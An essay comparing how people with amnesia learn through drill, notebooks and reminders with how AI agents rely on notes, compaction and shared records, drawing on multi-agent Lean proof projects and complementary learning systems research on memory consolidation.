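Patients with amnesia can often still complete a fragment such as CHA__ with a word they saw recently ("chair"), even when they don't remember seeing it. Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving used this ability in a teaching method they introduced in *Learning and retention of computer-related vocabulary in memory-impaired patients* (1986). A computer shows a definition, such as "to store a program on a disk", and adds letters of the answer (S, then SA, then SAV) until the patient gets it. On the next trial it shows one letter fewer than the patient needed last time. Eventually the patient types SAVE without seeing any letters.

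The method of vanishing cues worked, but its letter cues may not have been essential. Hunkin and Parkin (1995, *The method of vanishing cues*) compared it with ordinary rote learning, and neither method had an advantage in their first experiment.

In *Computer Learning by Memory-Impaired Patients*, Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986) taught programming to four people with head injuries and four controls. Both groups needed about the same number of hints when a command first came up. After that, the controls did far better.

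| Lesson | Average trials, patients | Average trials, controls |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying and clearing text | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Writing, running and saving a short program | 38.8 | 7.5 |
| Editing programs and loading them from disk | 30.5 | 6.8 |

Most of the patients became nearly as accurate as the controls and forgot little over the next one to three months. One of them, C.H., visited the laboratory more than 100 times and remembered none of the visits.

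The difference appeared when the researchers reworded a question. When they asked how to "protect a program so that it cannot be accidentally erased", as the lesson had put it, the patients correctly answered LOCK. When they asked how to make sure that a stored program "was not changed, over-written or deleted", only one patient got it right. The controls had no trouble with either version.

Then everyone had to write a four-line program that displayed the answers to four sums. They had already learned the arithmetic commands and how to number the lines of a program, but they had never combined the two. Three of the controls finished in under five minutes and the fourth took 22. All the patients left out the line numbers and couldn't find the mistake. They added the numbers only when a researcher asked, in the exact words of the lesson, "What goes before each instruction in a program?" Each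 patient needed almost an hour of prompting to finish.

Glisky and Schacter call this hyperspecific learning, meaning it works only when the situation closely matches the one in training. E.P.'s trouble with a new test format looks much the same.

### Training for a real job

H.D. had worked as a clerk at a large company in Toronto before encephalitis left her severely amnesic in 1980. The company later found her a simpler job, but in 1986 it planned to abolish that job. In *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, Glisky and Schacter (1987) describe how they trained her for a new one, copying details from cards into a nine-column computer display. Customers used the cards to record the meter readings of their rented copying machines.

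Each column had its own rule. Under "DOC #", for example, she had to enter only the last six digits of the card's serial number. She learned the rules by completing 28 sentences for each card, with vanishing cues. The first card took her nearly an hour and 60 hints, and the researchers seriously doubted whether to continue. By the thirtieth card she needed no hints, though each card still took about nine minutes.

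She then had 16 sessions of plain practice over two months. Her average time fell from 63 seconds a card to 14, about as fast as the company's experienced clerks. By then she had processed about 2,500 cards. She started work, and by her fourth month she was down to about 10 seconds a card.

H.D. still couldn't explain what she did. When a colleague asked over lunch which department she worked in, she could say only that she was doing a job on a computer. Her score on a standard memory test was 65 before the training and 63 after.

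Small differences between the laboratory and the office also caused trouble. The zero key was one place further to the right on the company's keyboard, which at first slowed her down and led to errors. She adapted within three days because she used the key constantly. In the third month she still needed prompting with some special keys, which came up only one to four times in each monthly session. The researchers then wrote an extra training program for those keys, and after that she managed on her own.

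Glisky and Schacter had deliberately chosen a job that did not require problem-solving or flexible use of knowledge, and they taught every step explicitly. Their second project, reported in *Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia* (1989), was more demanding. They trained H.D. to handle 11 further types of document, including invoices, credit notes and shipping tickets, and she had to learn more than 250 separate pieces of information. Many of the rules had exceptions, and a document headed "invoice" might really be a payment or an order.

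She learned this in stages, with a five-month break after the first one. Afterwards, she needed only five hints to complete 50 sentences that had originally taken 87 hints. After practising on 40 sample documents, she received 240 new ones and made very few errors. She was as fast on most batches of a single type as she had been on the familiar samples, but slower on mixed batches.

In her first week at work, she entered 979 documents at 49 seconds each and made 60 errors. In the fifth week, she entered 1,671 at 24 seconds each and made 16 errors. An experimenter sat with her throughout those five weeks, prompting her to correct mistakes and helping with unusual cases. She also had a tray for documents she didn't know how to handle. At first someone had to remind her to use it, but after two or three weeks she used it without reminders.

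H.D.'s knowledge was somewhat flexible, since she could apply the rules to new documents that were variations on types she knew. Duff and colleagues note that what patients learn is often inflexible unless the training includes variety, and H.D.'s training had plenty. Neither project had a control group, so it is unclear whether she had more trouble with new documents than a healthy trainee would have had. She could also eventually list all 11 document types from memory. This kind of recall normally depends on the system that amnesia damages, so what was left of that system may have helped her learn the job.

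### What follows for agents

With that reservation, H.D.'s case shows how much a person can learn through weight-like change without a working fast memory. She needed months of drill because she couldn't read the instructions and remember them. A frozen-weight agent has the reverse problem, since it can use new information in its context but can't change its weights, so her slowness and rigidity don't predict how it will do. It could hold all 250 of her rules in its context window and apply them to its first document.

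The patients' rigidity is more of a warning to a company considering updating its billing agent's weights. The patients could retain a lesson for months and still fail when someone rephrased the question. C.H. learned the LOCK command slowly, over many repetitions, and the learning stayed tied to one wording. Training the agent on a few hundred past complaints would make a lasting change, but it might then handle a double charge well only when the customer describes it in the familiar way. Models learn differently from injured brains, so this needs testing.

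H.D.'s two keyboard problems suggest that slow learning would help with frequent tasks. She got used to the moved zero key within days because she pressed it so often, but she couldn't learn the rarely used keys on the job. In six months of billing work, an agent reads thousands of log entries but closes the books only six times. If its weights changed as slowly as H.D.'s habits did, it might read the logs faster and more reliably, but it would still need good notes to close the books.

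## How far notes and reminders replace memory, in people and in agents

J.C. was 20 when an aneurysm burst in an artery at the back of his brain. When he began rehabilitation, he couldn't remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the next ten years he learned to compensate for many of his problems with an elaborate system of external aids, though he remained amnesic. Wilson, J.C. and Hughes (1997), in *Coping with amnesia*, trace how the system developed, using notes that J.C., his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept during those years.

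Psychologists took an interest in J.C. partly because he did so well, so his case shows what is possible rather than what is usual. His system also took a long time to develop, and he was still refining it after a decade. The aids made up for only part of what he had lost, since he could look up a plan but still not remember making it.

Kime, Lamb and Wilson's *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory* describes a 24-year-old woman who joined a day programme 20 months after the injury that caused her amnesia. Two weeks after joining, she still couldn't find the toilet. Written directions would have been little use to her unless she remembered that she had them. The programme used external cues to strengthen her procedural memory, the kind of memory that let Molaison get better at mirror drawing. If following a cue becomes a habit, a patient can do it without remembering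 who taught them or why.

McKay Moore Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer designed a three-stage training scheme for memory notebooks to address this problem. In the first stage, acquisition, patients learn what each part of the notebook is for. In the second, application, they practise when to write in it and when to look things up, often by acting out everyday situations. In the last, adaptation, they use the notebook in real life. In their review, *Memory rehabilitation*, Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) conclude that patients need intensive training before they can use such aids well.

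A language model gets most of its practice with notes before release, because developers can train it to write and search them. An agent can therefore use a notebook on its first day, whereas H.D. needed weeks to learn to use even a tray for difficult documents. But the agent doesn't learn from this general practice which details of one company's billing software it will later need in its notes.

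### Reminders that arrive on their own

An electronic aid, unlike a diary, can attract the person's attention at the right moment. The most studied is NeuroPage, a pager that sounds or vibrates and shows a message such as a reminder to take medicine. Somebody else programs it, so the wearer has little to learn. Baldwin and Powell (2014), in *Google Calendar*, list eight studies of NeuroPage. In all eight, people carried out significantly more of their chosen tasks with the pager than before they had it.

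In a randomised trial, 12 people with brain injuries tried both a paper diary and Google Calendar, which sent text messages to their phones. Both aids helped, but the calendar helped more, and the participants liked the timed messages best. In another study, text alerts helped two people with mild to moderate memory problems, but not three with more severe problems, who also had trouble planning and controlling what they did.

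Baldwin and Powell's study followed one man, J.A., who was 43 and had severe memory problems after an assault. He refused to use a diary or sticky notes because he believed people would think less of him, but he accepted text messages because everyone gets them. For six weeks, his partner recorded how often he forgot appointments, rehabilitation sessions and visits to the mosque. After a week of practice, he received several alerts for each event, from the night before to five minutes before, and his partner kept records for another six weeks.

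The headline "90% improvement" measures how consistently J.A. improved, and does not necessarily mean that he forgot 90% less. Baldwin and Powell compared each of the six earlier weeks with each of the six later ones. J.A. forgot a smaller share of events in the later week in 32.5 of the 36 pairs, or 90%, with ties counting as half.

In the eleventh week J.A. mislaid his phone and forgot a third of his events. Once he found it, he forgot none for the rest of the study. This unplanned interruption is the study's best evidence that the alerts kept him from forgetting. Weeks of getting to appointments on time with alerts had not taught him to do it without them. He also kept forgetting to pass messages to his partner, for which he had no alerts.

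A researcher entered every event in J.A.'s calendar during those six weeks, after asking his partner each Monday or so what was coming up and texting J.A. daily with the same question. J.A. had learned to make entries, with an illustrated guide and eight weeks of lessons, but did so only in the practice week. The study is therefore good evidence that someone with severe amnesia can act on reminders that another person keeps accurate, but an agent usually has to write the reminders as well.

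### Where notes fail

These cases suggest that a person or agent who relies on notes has to know that a note exists, check it without being told to, trust it to the right degree and keep it current. An agent can fail at any of the four.

| Condition | In patients | In agents | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a note exists | Someone who has forgotten writing a note has no reason to look for it | Compaction drops the only mention of the note, or a search uses the wrong words | The note is about a "pending charge" and the agent searches for "billed twice" |
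| Checking it unprompted | A diary stays shut | The agent acts before it searches | It issues a refund without looking up whom to ask in finance |
| Trusting it to the right degree | J.A. rejected aids that others could see | The agent ignores a correct note or follows a wrong one | It applies a workaround although the log in front of it shows a different fault |
| Keeping it current | A researcher had to enter J.A.'s events | The store fills with stale notes | It uses a tax rule that changed in the spring |

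The harness can remind the agent, as a pager reminds a person. For example, it can search the store before every refund and put the results in the context, whether or not the agent asks for them. This works for situations the engineers foresaw. If they make the harness search before every action, the context fills with irrelevant notes, and some models have given such notes too much weight.

Compaction causes a different problem, because the agent may not be able to tell that anything is missing. Suppose an agent working on a double charge learns that one customer's refund must wait for a signature. The context fills up and is replaced by a summary: "Double charge traced to late confirmation; code corrected; refunds in progress." The summary is accurate but omits the signature requirement, so the agent sends that refund along with the rest. A search would have found the requirement if the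 agent had written it to the store first, but the summary gives the agent no reason to search.

Some developers try to avoid compaction. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports advice from Clement Pang, who had spent six months building a system for directing many agents. Pang keeps a project's specification outside any agent's context, where all the agents can search and edit it. When an agent has been running for a long time, a new one can exchange information with it and then replace it. The handover still passes on only a selection of the old agent's information, but the new agent can ask questions before the old one stops, which it can't do with a summary.

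### How small misses add up

Even a good search becomes unreliable when a job needs many notes at once. Suppose the agent finds each note it needs 95% of the time, and missing one doesn't affect its chance of finding the others. A routine complaint might need 6 notes, and the agent would find all of them 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Closing the books at month-end might need 20, and it would find all 20 only 36% of the time.

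| Notes needed | Each found 95% of the time | Each found 99.5% of the time | Each found 95% of the time, with a second search for any that are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the second search is as good as the first and fails independently of it. In that case, the agent only has to discover that something is missing and look again with the same search engine, which is why it matters so much whether a job gives quick feedback.

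In practice, misses are rarely independent. If all 20 notes are in one checklist, the agent will probably find either all of them or none, so its chance of finding all 20 is close to 95%. Repeated attempts can also fail together. J.A. had several alerts for each event, which may have helped because he could overlook one and still catch the next, but they all went to the same phone. Similarly, an agent that searches three times with nearly the same words may miss the same note each time.

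When a note is missing, the agent may be able to work out the answer again from the code, though this takes time. Missing notes are most worrying for things it can't work out, such as a promise that someone in sales made to a customer over the phone.

### Eleven days on a shared record

The most impressive long runs so far come from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages written for human experts. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People expected this to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving about 29,500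 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to do first, but people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents started well, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the eventual success to Prove2Me, a platform from researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the group that built it, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent facing a hard theorem could split it into smaller statements and post them. Other agents could ask the platform which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse it.

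The platform recorded what was proved, what was open and what depended on what, so no agent had to remember the state of the project. The earlier failures and the later success weren't a controlled experiment, but they fit the clinical evidence. Capable agents with an ordinary record got lost, much as a patient with a notebook can. They did far better when the record also showed them what to do next.

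Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day log of the run, and several entries concern memory. On the tenth day, an agent took on a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks. It finished in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier in the run already contained the hard part in another form. An engineer's experience on a project often consists of this kind of reuse, and the agent managed it within a few days of writing the original proof.

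Other entries show errors in notes and in recall. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan estimated "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major part, but agents proved it that evening. On the last day, one agent's record still listed the main theorem as open minutes after the platform had marked it proved. The agent noticed the conflict and queried the platform again before drawing any conclusion. Another agent misremembered a standard mathematical quantity as 1, when a colleague had given it as 2. It saw that 1 didn't fit a known formula and worked out that the colleague was right. The agents seem to have been good at checking both notes and their own recall, although Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts.

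A second run tested how much of this depended on Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with general-purpose tools. They kept their work in a shared repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. One agent led the other 999, and the harness sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, a simple version of the pager. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

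The second team had a head start, though. It received 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved, along with 60 statements to prove, including the main theorem. It also ran on a newer model. The result still suggests that a later team can use a good record from an earlier one with very little further explanation, but it doesn't show that a special platform was unnecessary in the first place.

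Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even larger project. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places. The agents started with a blueprint that draws on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish this initial blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

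The model's weights probably did not change during the Fermat runs. Anthropic describes the model in the first run as a general-purpose research model, attributes the success to the platform, and mentions no training during the run. In the second, all 1,000 agents called the model through a common gateway, and the run lasted little more than a day. Axiom's project lasted 24 days, long enough for a company to retrain a model several times, so the same assumption is less safe there. The Fermat runs are therefore better evidence that agents with frozen weights can do very large jobs from a shared record.

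### What the proof checker contributed

Success with Lean does not show that an agent with a good database can run a billing system for six months, because Lean removed most of the difficulties in the table of failures and few other jobs have anything like it.

A proved theorem does not go out of date, so an agent that finds one in the store can use it without checking who wrote it, when, or whether anything has changed since. The agent's note about the payment provider needs those checks, because it was correct in March but the provider may have changed its system in May.

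Lean also made it safe to forget the details. One agent's proof of a single step ran to 7,300 lines, but anyone who wanted to use the result needed only its statement. Mathematics is unusual in that such a short summary can replace so much work with no loss. A morning spent on refunds can't be summarized as safely, because nobody can be sure which details will matter for the next job.

Most importantly, an agent that forgot a necessary condition could not get its proof past the checker, so it had to search its notes again. The last column of the table shows the effect of this second search, which raises the chance of having all 20 notes from 36% to 95%. A billing agent that forgets one contract's unusual rounding rule gets no such signal. The software still produces a normal-looking invoice, and the customer may or may not complain.

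Even so, automatic checking wasn't enough. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show an agent that a statement is false before the agent spends a day trying to prove it, so other agents usually reviewed statements first. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false statement, and another caught it by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The platform also checked statements one at a time, so Anthropic had the whole proof recompiled and rechecked.

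### Long jobs without a checker

There is less evidence about long jobs with weak feedback, and it is less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a directory of files with agents that worked alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team that shared files solved about as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. In another test, four agents worked together to write the smallest program they could that recognised handwritten digits with high accuracy. Their program took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution.

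In both kinds of task, agents can measure how well they are doing. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress, or when computing power is short. One likely reason is that mistakes spread through a shared store as easily as discoveries. Without a score to show that an idea is bad, the team may keep building on it instead of dropping it.

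An active, well-documented project can still go badly. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a Minecraft experiment in which 50 agents had three hours and a single goal, to "build a thriving civilization". They could write to shared files and message one another. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree in reach. One agent became the leader and wrote a plan for the settlement. The agents went on to create a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and sent about 5,900 messages, but they spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food.

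The agents had plenty of records of who could eat what, but the records did not lead to more food. The experiment can't show whether memory was the cause, because it lasted only three hours and the agents may have been poor at the game. It does show that having many recorded rules and decisions is no evidence that a job is going well, which a manager should remember when reading the agent's notes in month two.

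Ordinary software work is somewhere between Lean and Minecraft. Tests can catch many errors, but not a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. In August 2026, Anthropic studied this kind of work by having groups of agents build text-based fantasy games in 12-hour runs, with a shared forum and repository. Anthropic notes that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work, and that these dependencies keep changing in large software projects. A better-organised record can at least save money. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared older and newer systems of agents that built the database program SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

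The manager can also create some of the missing feedback. The harness could compare each day's charges with the payment provider's records, and each month's invoices with the previous month's, flagging any customer whose total jumped. A second agent could review changes to the code. Pang finds that reviewers who never saw the original discussion often spot an option the first agent hadn't considered, so a lack of memory can be useful here. People can do some of the checking too. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and Claude carrying out the work. But as with J.A., if a person keeps the notes accurate and catches the omissions, the agent's success is partly that person's.

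### Training models to keep better notes

Some people expect these problems to shrink even if agents never update their weights on the job. They argue that a long context window, good summaries and detailed documentation can supply nearly everything an agent needs to know about one company. They think agents have kept poor notes mainly because they have had little practice at a hard skill, which includes separating what an agent learned today from what any copy of the model already knows.

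Developers could train this skill directly. A model would finish a job and write notes, then a fresh copy would do several more jobs with access to those notes. Training would reward the model for how well all the jobs went, with a small penalty for the length of the notes. Most of the later jobs would be similar to the first, but a few would be unrelated so that the model also learned when not to use its notes. Compaction is much the same task because it also involves writing a short text for a successor, so progress on one should help with the other.

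This proposal changes the weights, but only in training before release. The deployed agent would be better at keeping notes for any employer, but would still have to learn about this billing software through its notes.

An agent could probably keep months of notes in its context window. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and half of it is reserved for notes. If the agent does ten jobs a day and adds 1,000 tokens after each, it will fill the space in 50 days. To make the space last 180 days, it must keep the average below about 280 tokens per job, or a couple of hundred words. That looks feasible, because most jobs teach little that is new and the details can go into documents that the agent searches when needed. A newer model might also take over the notes within those months and shorten them further.

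The argument is strongest, and fairly convincing, for facts that someone can write down. The Fermat runs show how much agents can do with a record they trust. The argument is weaker on how notes get tested. The training method is a proposal and needs experiments. It also requires jobs that a computer can score, so it would probably teach note-keeping best in work where Lean or a test suite already makes notes reliable. The reward also has to arrive soon enough. If a note from the first week matters only in the fifth month, a training run that covers ten short jobs will not teach the model to write it.

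Better notes also don't improve the agent's general ability. An engineer who has closed the books five times may notice sooner that a total looks wrong, without being able to explain how. The agent can pass on only what it managed to put into words. It is a separate question whether changing the weights would preserve more than compaction does, and what the drawbacks would be.

A new model that shortens notes inherited from an old one may delete something that still matters, because it lacks the context in which they were written. The entry on the customer with odd rounding, for example, might look like a leftover from a fixed bug. If the new model deletes it, the next invoice will be wrong by a few cents, and the tests won't catch the error.

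## Why brains consolidate memories, and when it pays

The brain first stores memories of new events in the hippocampus, although lasting knowledge ends up in the neocortex. This indirect process seems wasteful and can take years.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) used artificial neural networks to explain why brains consolidate memories. According to their complementary learning systems theory, a network that is good at finding general patterns can't also store single events quickly without damaging what it has already learned. A brain that has to do both therefore needs two systems.

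### How new learning overwrites old

McClelland and colleagues worked with a small network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals. Given the inputs "robin" and "can", for example, it should switch on the outputs "grow", "move" and "fly". Training compares the network's outputs with the right ones and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After 500 passes through the facts, the network's internal patterns for robin and canary were similar to each other and very different from its pattern for oak. When it then learned that a sparrow is a bird, it also attributed to the sparrow the features and abilities that robins and canaries share, though nobody had trained it on those facts about sparrows.

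The network generalises like this because different facts share the same weights, but sharing also means that learning new facts can erase old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with lists of word pairs. Their network learned pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". People who learn both lists can still recall more than half of the first. The network had lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

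McClelland and colleagues showed how this happens by teaching Rumelhart's network that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. In one version of the simulation, the network practised only the penguin facts. Learning not to answer "fly" for the penguin changed weights that its answers for the robin and canary also depended on. The practice didn't include robins, so the network's worsening answers about them produced no error for training to correct. The network began to give the penguin's answers for other animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. Only its answers for fish improved, because fish can swim and can't fly.

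In the other version, the penguin facts were mixed in with all the old ones. If a change made the robin's answers worse, training corrected the error the next time "robin" appeared. Only changes that worked for all the facts could build up, and these gradually gave the penguin its own representation. This interleaved learning took much more practice but hardly disturbed what the network had already learned.

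Each change also has to be small. Suppose a weight w tracks the average of some quantity x that varies from one experience to the next. Each experience changes the weight by

Δw = ε(x − w),

where ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If ε is 1, the weight always equals the latest experience, however unusual that was. If ε is 0.1, the weight becomes a running average, and chance affects it about as little as it would affect a plain average of 19 experiences. Small steps are also safer because changing one weight alters the effect of changing the others.

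A network could avoid overwriting old memories by giving each memory its own units, but then learning about robins would no longer help it learn about sparrows. McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain combines this design with one in which memories share units.

1. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, as a pattern that overlaps little with other patterns.
2. Later, during recollection, rest or sleep, the pattern becomes active again and brings back some of the original activity in the neocortex.
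3. Each of these replays changes the neocortex's connections a little. Replays of different events alternate with one another and with new experience, so the practice is interleaved.
4. The hippocampal pattern fades. By then the neocortex has usually learned what many events have in common, but often not the details that belonged to only one of them.

The theory also offers an explanation for hyperspecific learning. C.H. could learn the LOCK command only through small changes to the connections that were active while she practised, so what she learned stayed tied to that practice.

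### Evidence for replay

Some of the best evidence for a gradual change comes from the timing of brain damage. In one experiment, researchers shocked rats in a particular chamber and later damaged their hippocampus. Rats that had the surgery within a day of the shocks showed no sign of remembering the chamber, but those that had it weeks later remembered much more. If the neocortex had received a full copy on the first day, the early group should have remembered at least as much as the late group. Monkeys lost what they had learned two or four weeks before surgery but kept older memories. Some people with severe damage lose memories from the previous 15 years or more.

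Replay of waking brain activity during sleep might cause the change. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats as they explored, and as they slept before and afterwards. Neurons that fired together during exploration also fired together in the sleep that followed, in bursts lasting about a tenth of a second, but had not done so in the earlier sleep. Davis and Gaskell add that the replay keeps the original order.

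In 1995 there was little direct evidence that such replay reached the neocortex. A 2026 study from NYU Langone, reported by Neuroscience News, helps fill this gap. It found that neurons linking the hippocampus to the cortex remain very active during sleep and replay patterns from waking hours.

Sleep experiments in people are harder to interpret. If one group learns in the evening and sleeps while another learns in the morning and stays awake, the time of day might explain the difference. If researchers instead keep one group up all night, tiredness might explain it. Davis and Gaskell still find the overall case that sleep helps memory convincing. In one of the stronger experiments, researchers boosted the slow brain waves of deep sleep with weak electrical stimulation, and people remembered more word pairs afterwards. In another, people who had learned separately that B ranks above C, C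 above D and D above E found it easier after sleep to work out that B ranks above E.

These results make replay a good candidate for the cause of consolidation, but a memory benefit from sleep doesn't show that replayed events are training the neocortex. Some consolidation probably also starts before sleep, since the epilepsy patients forgot word lists within eight waking hours.

### New facts that fit

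A 2007 experiment by Tse and colleagues challenged the theory's apparent implication that the neocortex always learns slowly. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes the experiment in detail.

Rats tasted a flavoured pellet in a start box, then searched an arena 1.6 metres square for more food of that flavour. Each of six flavours had its own hiding place. The rats had one trial per flavour in each daily session and improved gradually over 16 sessions. Then, in a single session, two new flavours with new hiding places replaced two of the old ones. The next day, the rats searched mostly in the right new places.

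Forty-eight hours after that session, some of the rats had surgery that destroyed much of the hippocampus. Once they recovered, they still remembered both the old and the new hiding places, but they couldn't learn new ones. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*, a review, says such memories normally take several weeks to become independent of the hippocampus. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats had learned nothing measurable about two new flavours after one session, so knowing the arena apparently made the difference. But the hippocampus was still intact for the first two days, so the neocortex may have depended on it.

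McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network and taught it about a trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds. With the same learning rate as before and no interleaving, the network learned about either animal quickly, with little damage to its other knowledge. Learning about the penguin was again slow and damaged what the network already knew. Slow learning therefore mainly protects existing knowledge from new facts that conflict with it.

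A follow-up experiment on rats supports this. One session with two new flavours in a familiar arena switched on genes linked to changing connections in the neocortex far more than a session with six new flavours in an unfamiliar arena did. But Rumelhart's network contains nothing like a rat's sense of place, so it matches the animal results only loosely. Van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013) note in *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations* that information which fits prior knowledge is often easier for people to remember, though some studies don't find this.

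In the billing case, a payment provider that confirms charges late is like the trout, because many payment systems do something similar. The old customer with odd rounding is like the penguin. If training put that customer's contract into the weights without mixing in ordinary ones, other customers' bills might also be wrong.

### What happens to the original memory

Researchers disagree about what consolidation does to a memory, partly because different patients, and different tests of the same patient, support different theories.

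| Theory | What consolidation does | Patient findings it explains well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The neocortex takes over the whole memory, which then no longer needs the hippocampus | Many patients lose recent memories and keep old ones | Some patients know about their early lives but can't relive any event |
| Multiple traces | The hippocampus keeps the details for life and adds a trace at each recall, while general knowledge becomes independent | Some patients lose detailed memories from their whole lives but keep facts | Some patients with severe damage seem to remember old events normally |
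| Transformation into gist | The neocortex builds a simpler version, which can exist alongside the detailed one | Patients can often describe old events in outline without re-experiencing them | It gives no measure of how much of a memory will change |

Henry Molaison's case fits more than one theory. His apparently normal older memories support transfer, but his inability to relive particular episodes fits the other two theories better. A patient can give a convincing account of a childhood holiday from general knowledge and family stories, so a test that doesn't ask for the details of a single day may miss the loss. Semantic dementia doesn't distinguish between the theories either, because all three place general knowledge in the neocortex and so predict that damage there will erode it while memories of recent events survive.

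*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) shows how one mechanism could produce most of these findings. One network represents the hippocampus and memorises each image after seeing it once. Random activity makes it reproduce stored images, and these replays train a second network, which represents the neocortex. The second network learns to compress an image into a few hidden variables and rebuild it from them. After training on 10,000 replayed images of simple shapes, it could complete an image from a part.

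In an extended version, the first network stores only a rough description of an event and the details that existing knowledge can't supply. When someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the hippocampus keeps a rough description of the scene and the details of the animal, because existing knowledge of forests is enough to rebuild the trees. As replay continues, the neocortex can rebuild more of the event by itself. In this model, old knowledge survives hippocampal damage, but vivid and unusual details are lost. The model also explains a typical error in healthy people, who may "remember" a chair that wasn't in an office because offices usually have chairs.

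Spens and Burgess's account is the most persuasive of these because it specifies which parts of a memory should depend on the hippocampus and for how long. But it is still only a simulation, and its hippocampal network doesn't include fading or limited space, even though saving space is one of the main reasons for storing only the surprising parts of a memory.

### Other ways to protect old memories

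Besides replay, the brain may protect memories from being overwritten by restricting where on a neuron learning takes place. *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, 2026) models learning on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. In the model, inhibitory neurons allow changes on some branches and block them on others, depending on the context. The same neuron can then belong to several memories, each stored on a different branch, and learning a new one does not overwrite the others.

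In tests, the simulated neurons recalled whole patterns from parts, combined patterns across brain areas, and used sounds to tell apart images that looked the same, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster behind the work. Experiments still have to confirm the mechanism (The Transmitter, *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’*, 2026). Mesa's *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (2026) gives some support for its starting point, reporting evidence that dendrites can store information on their own.

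If the model is right, memories can share neurons without being overwritten, and a brain could learn some things quickly in the neocortex without harming older memories. But the tests covered keeping memories apart and linking them. They don't show whether a network with this protection would still apply what it learned about robins to a sparrow, which was the reason for sharing weights.

There is a similar trade-off in the hippocampus. Marcos (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, describes experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar events distinct. When researchers reduced inhibition there while mice were learning, the mice were later better at telling similar experiences apart, but their memories interfered with one another more, especially when they had many. More inhibition made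 the memories stable, but the mice confused similar experiences.

### Why complete consolidation can do harm

The original theory explains why consolidation should be slow, but assumes that more of it is better. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that a brain should consolidate a memory only as far as this improves generalisation, meaning the brain's predictions about new cases.

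Their model has three networks. The "teacher" stands for the world. It turns 100 input numbers into one output by a fixed rule, then adds random noise. The "student" stands for the neocortex. It starts with all its weights at zero and is trained to reproduce the rule. The "notebook" stands for the hippocampus. It stores 100 examples from the teacher, each after a single exposure, and replays them to train the student.

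From the start, the notebook could reproduce the stored examples almost perfectly, but it was poor at predicting new ones. Without noise, every further round of replay improved the student's predictions. With moderate noise, its predictions improved at first and then got worse, even as it became better at reproducing the old examples. With very strong noise, any replay made its predictions worse.

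The student had started to learn the noise, which statisticians call overfitting. Small learning steps average out noise when every experience is new, as in McClelland and colleagues' argument. But replay repeats the same examples with the same errors, which don't average out. The risk of overfitting was greatest when the notebook held about as many examples as the student had weights. Replay could also help most at that point, if it stopped before the student began to learn the noise.

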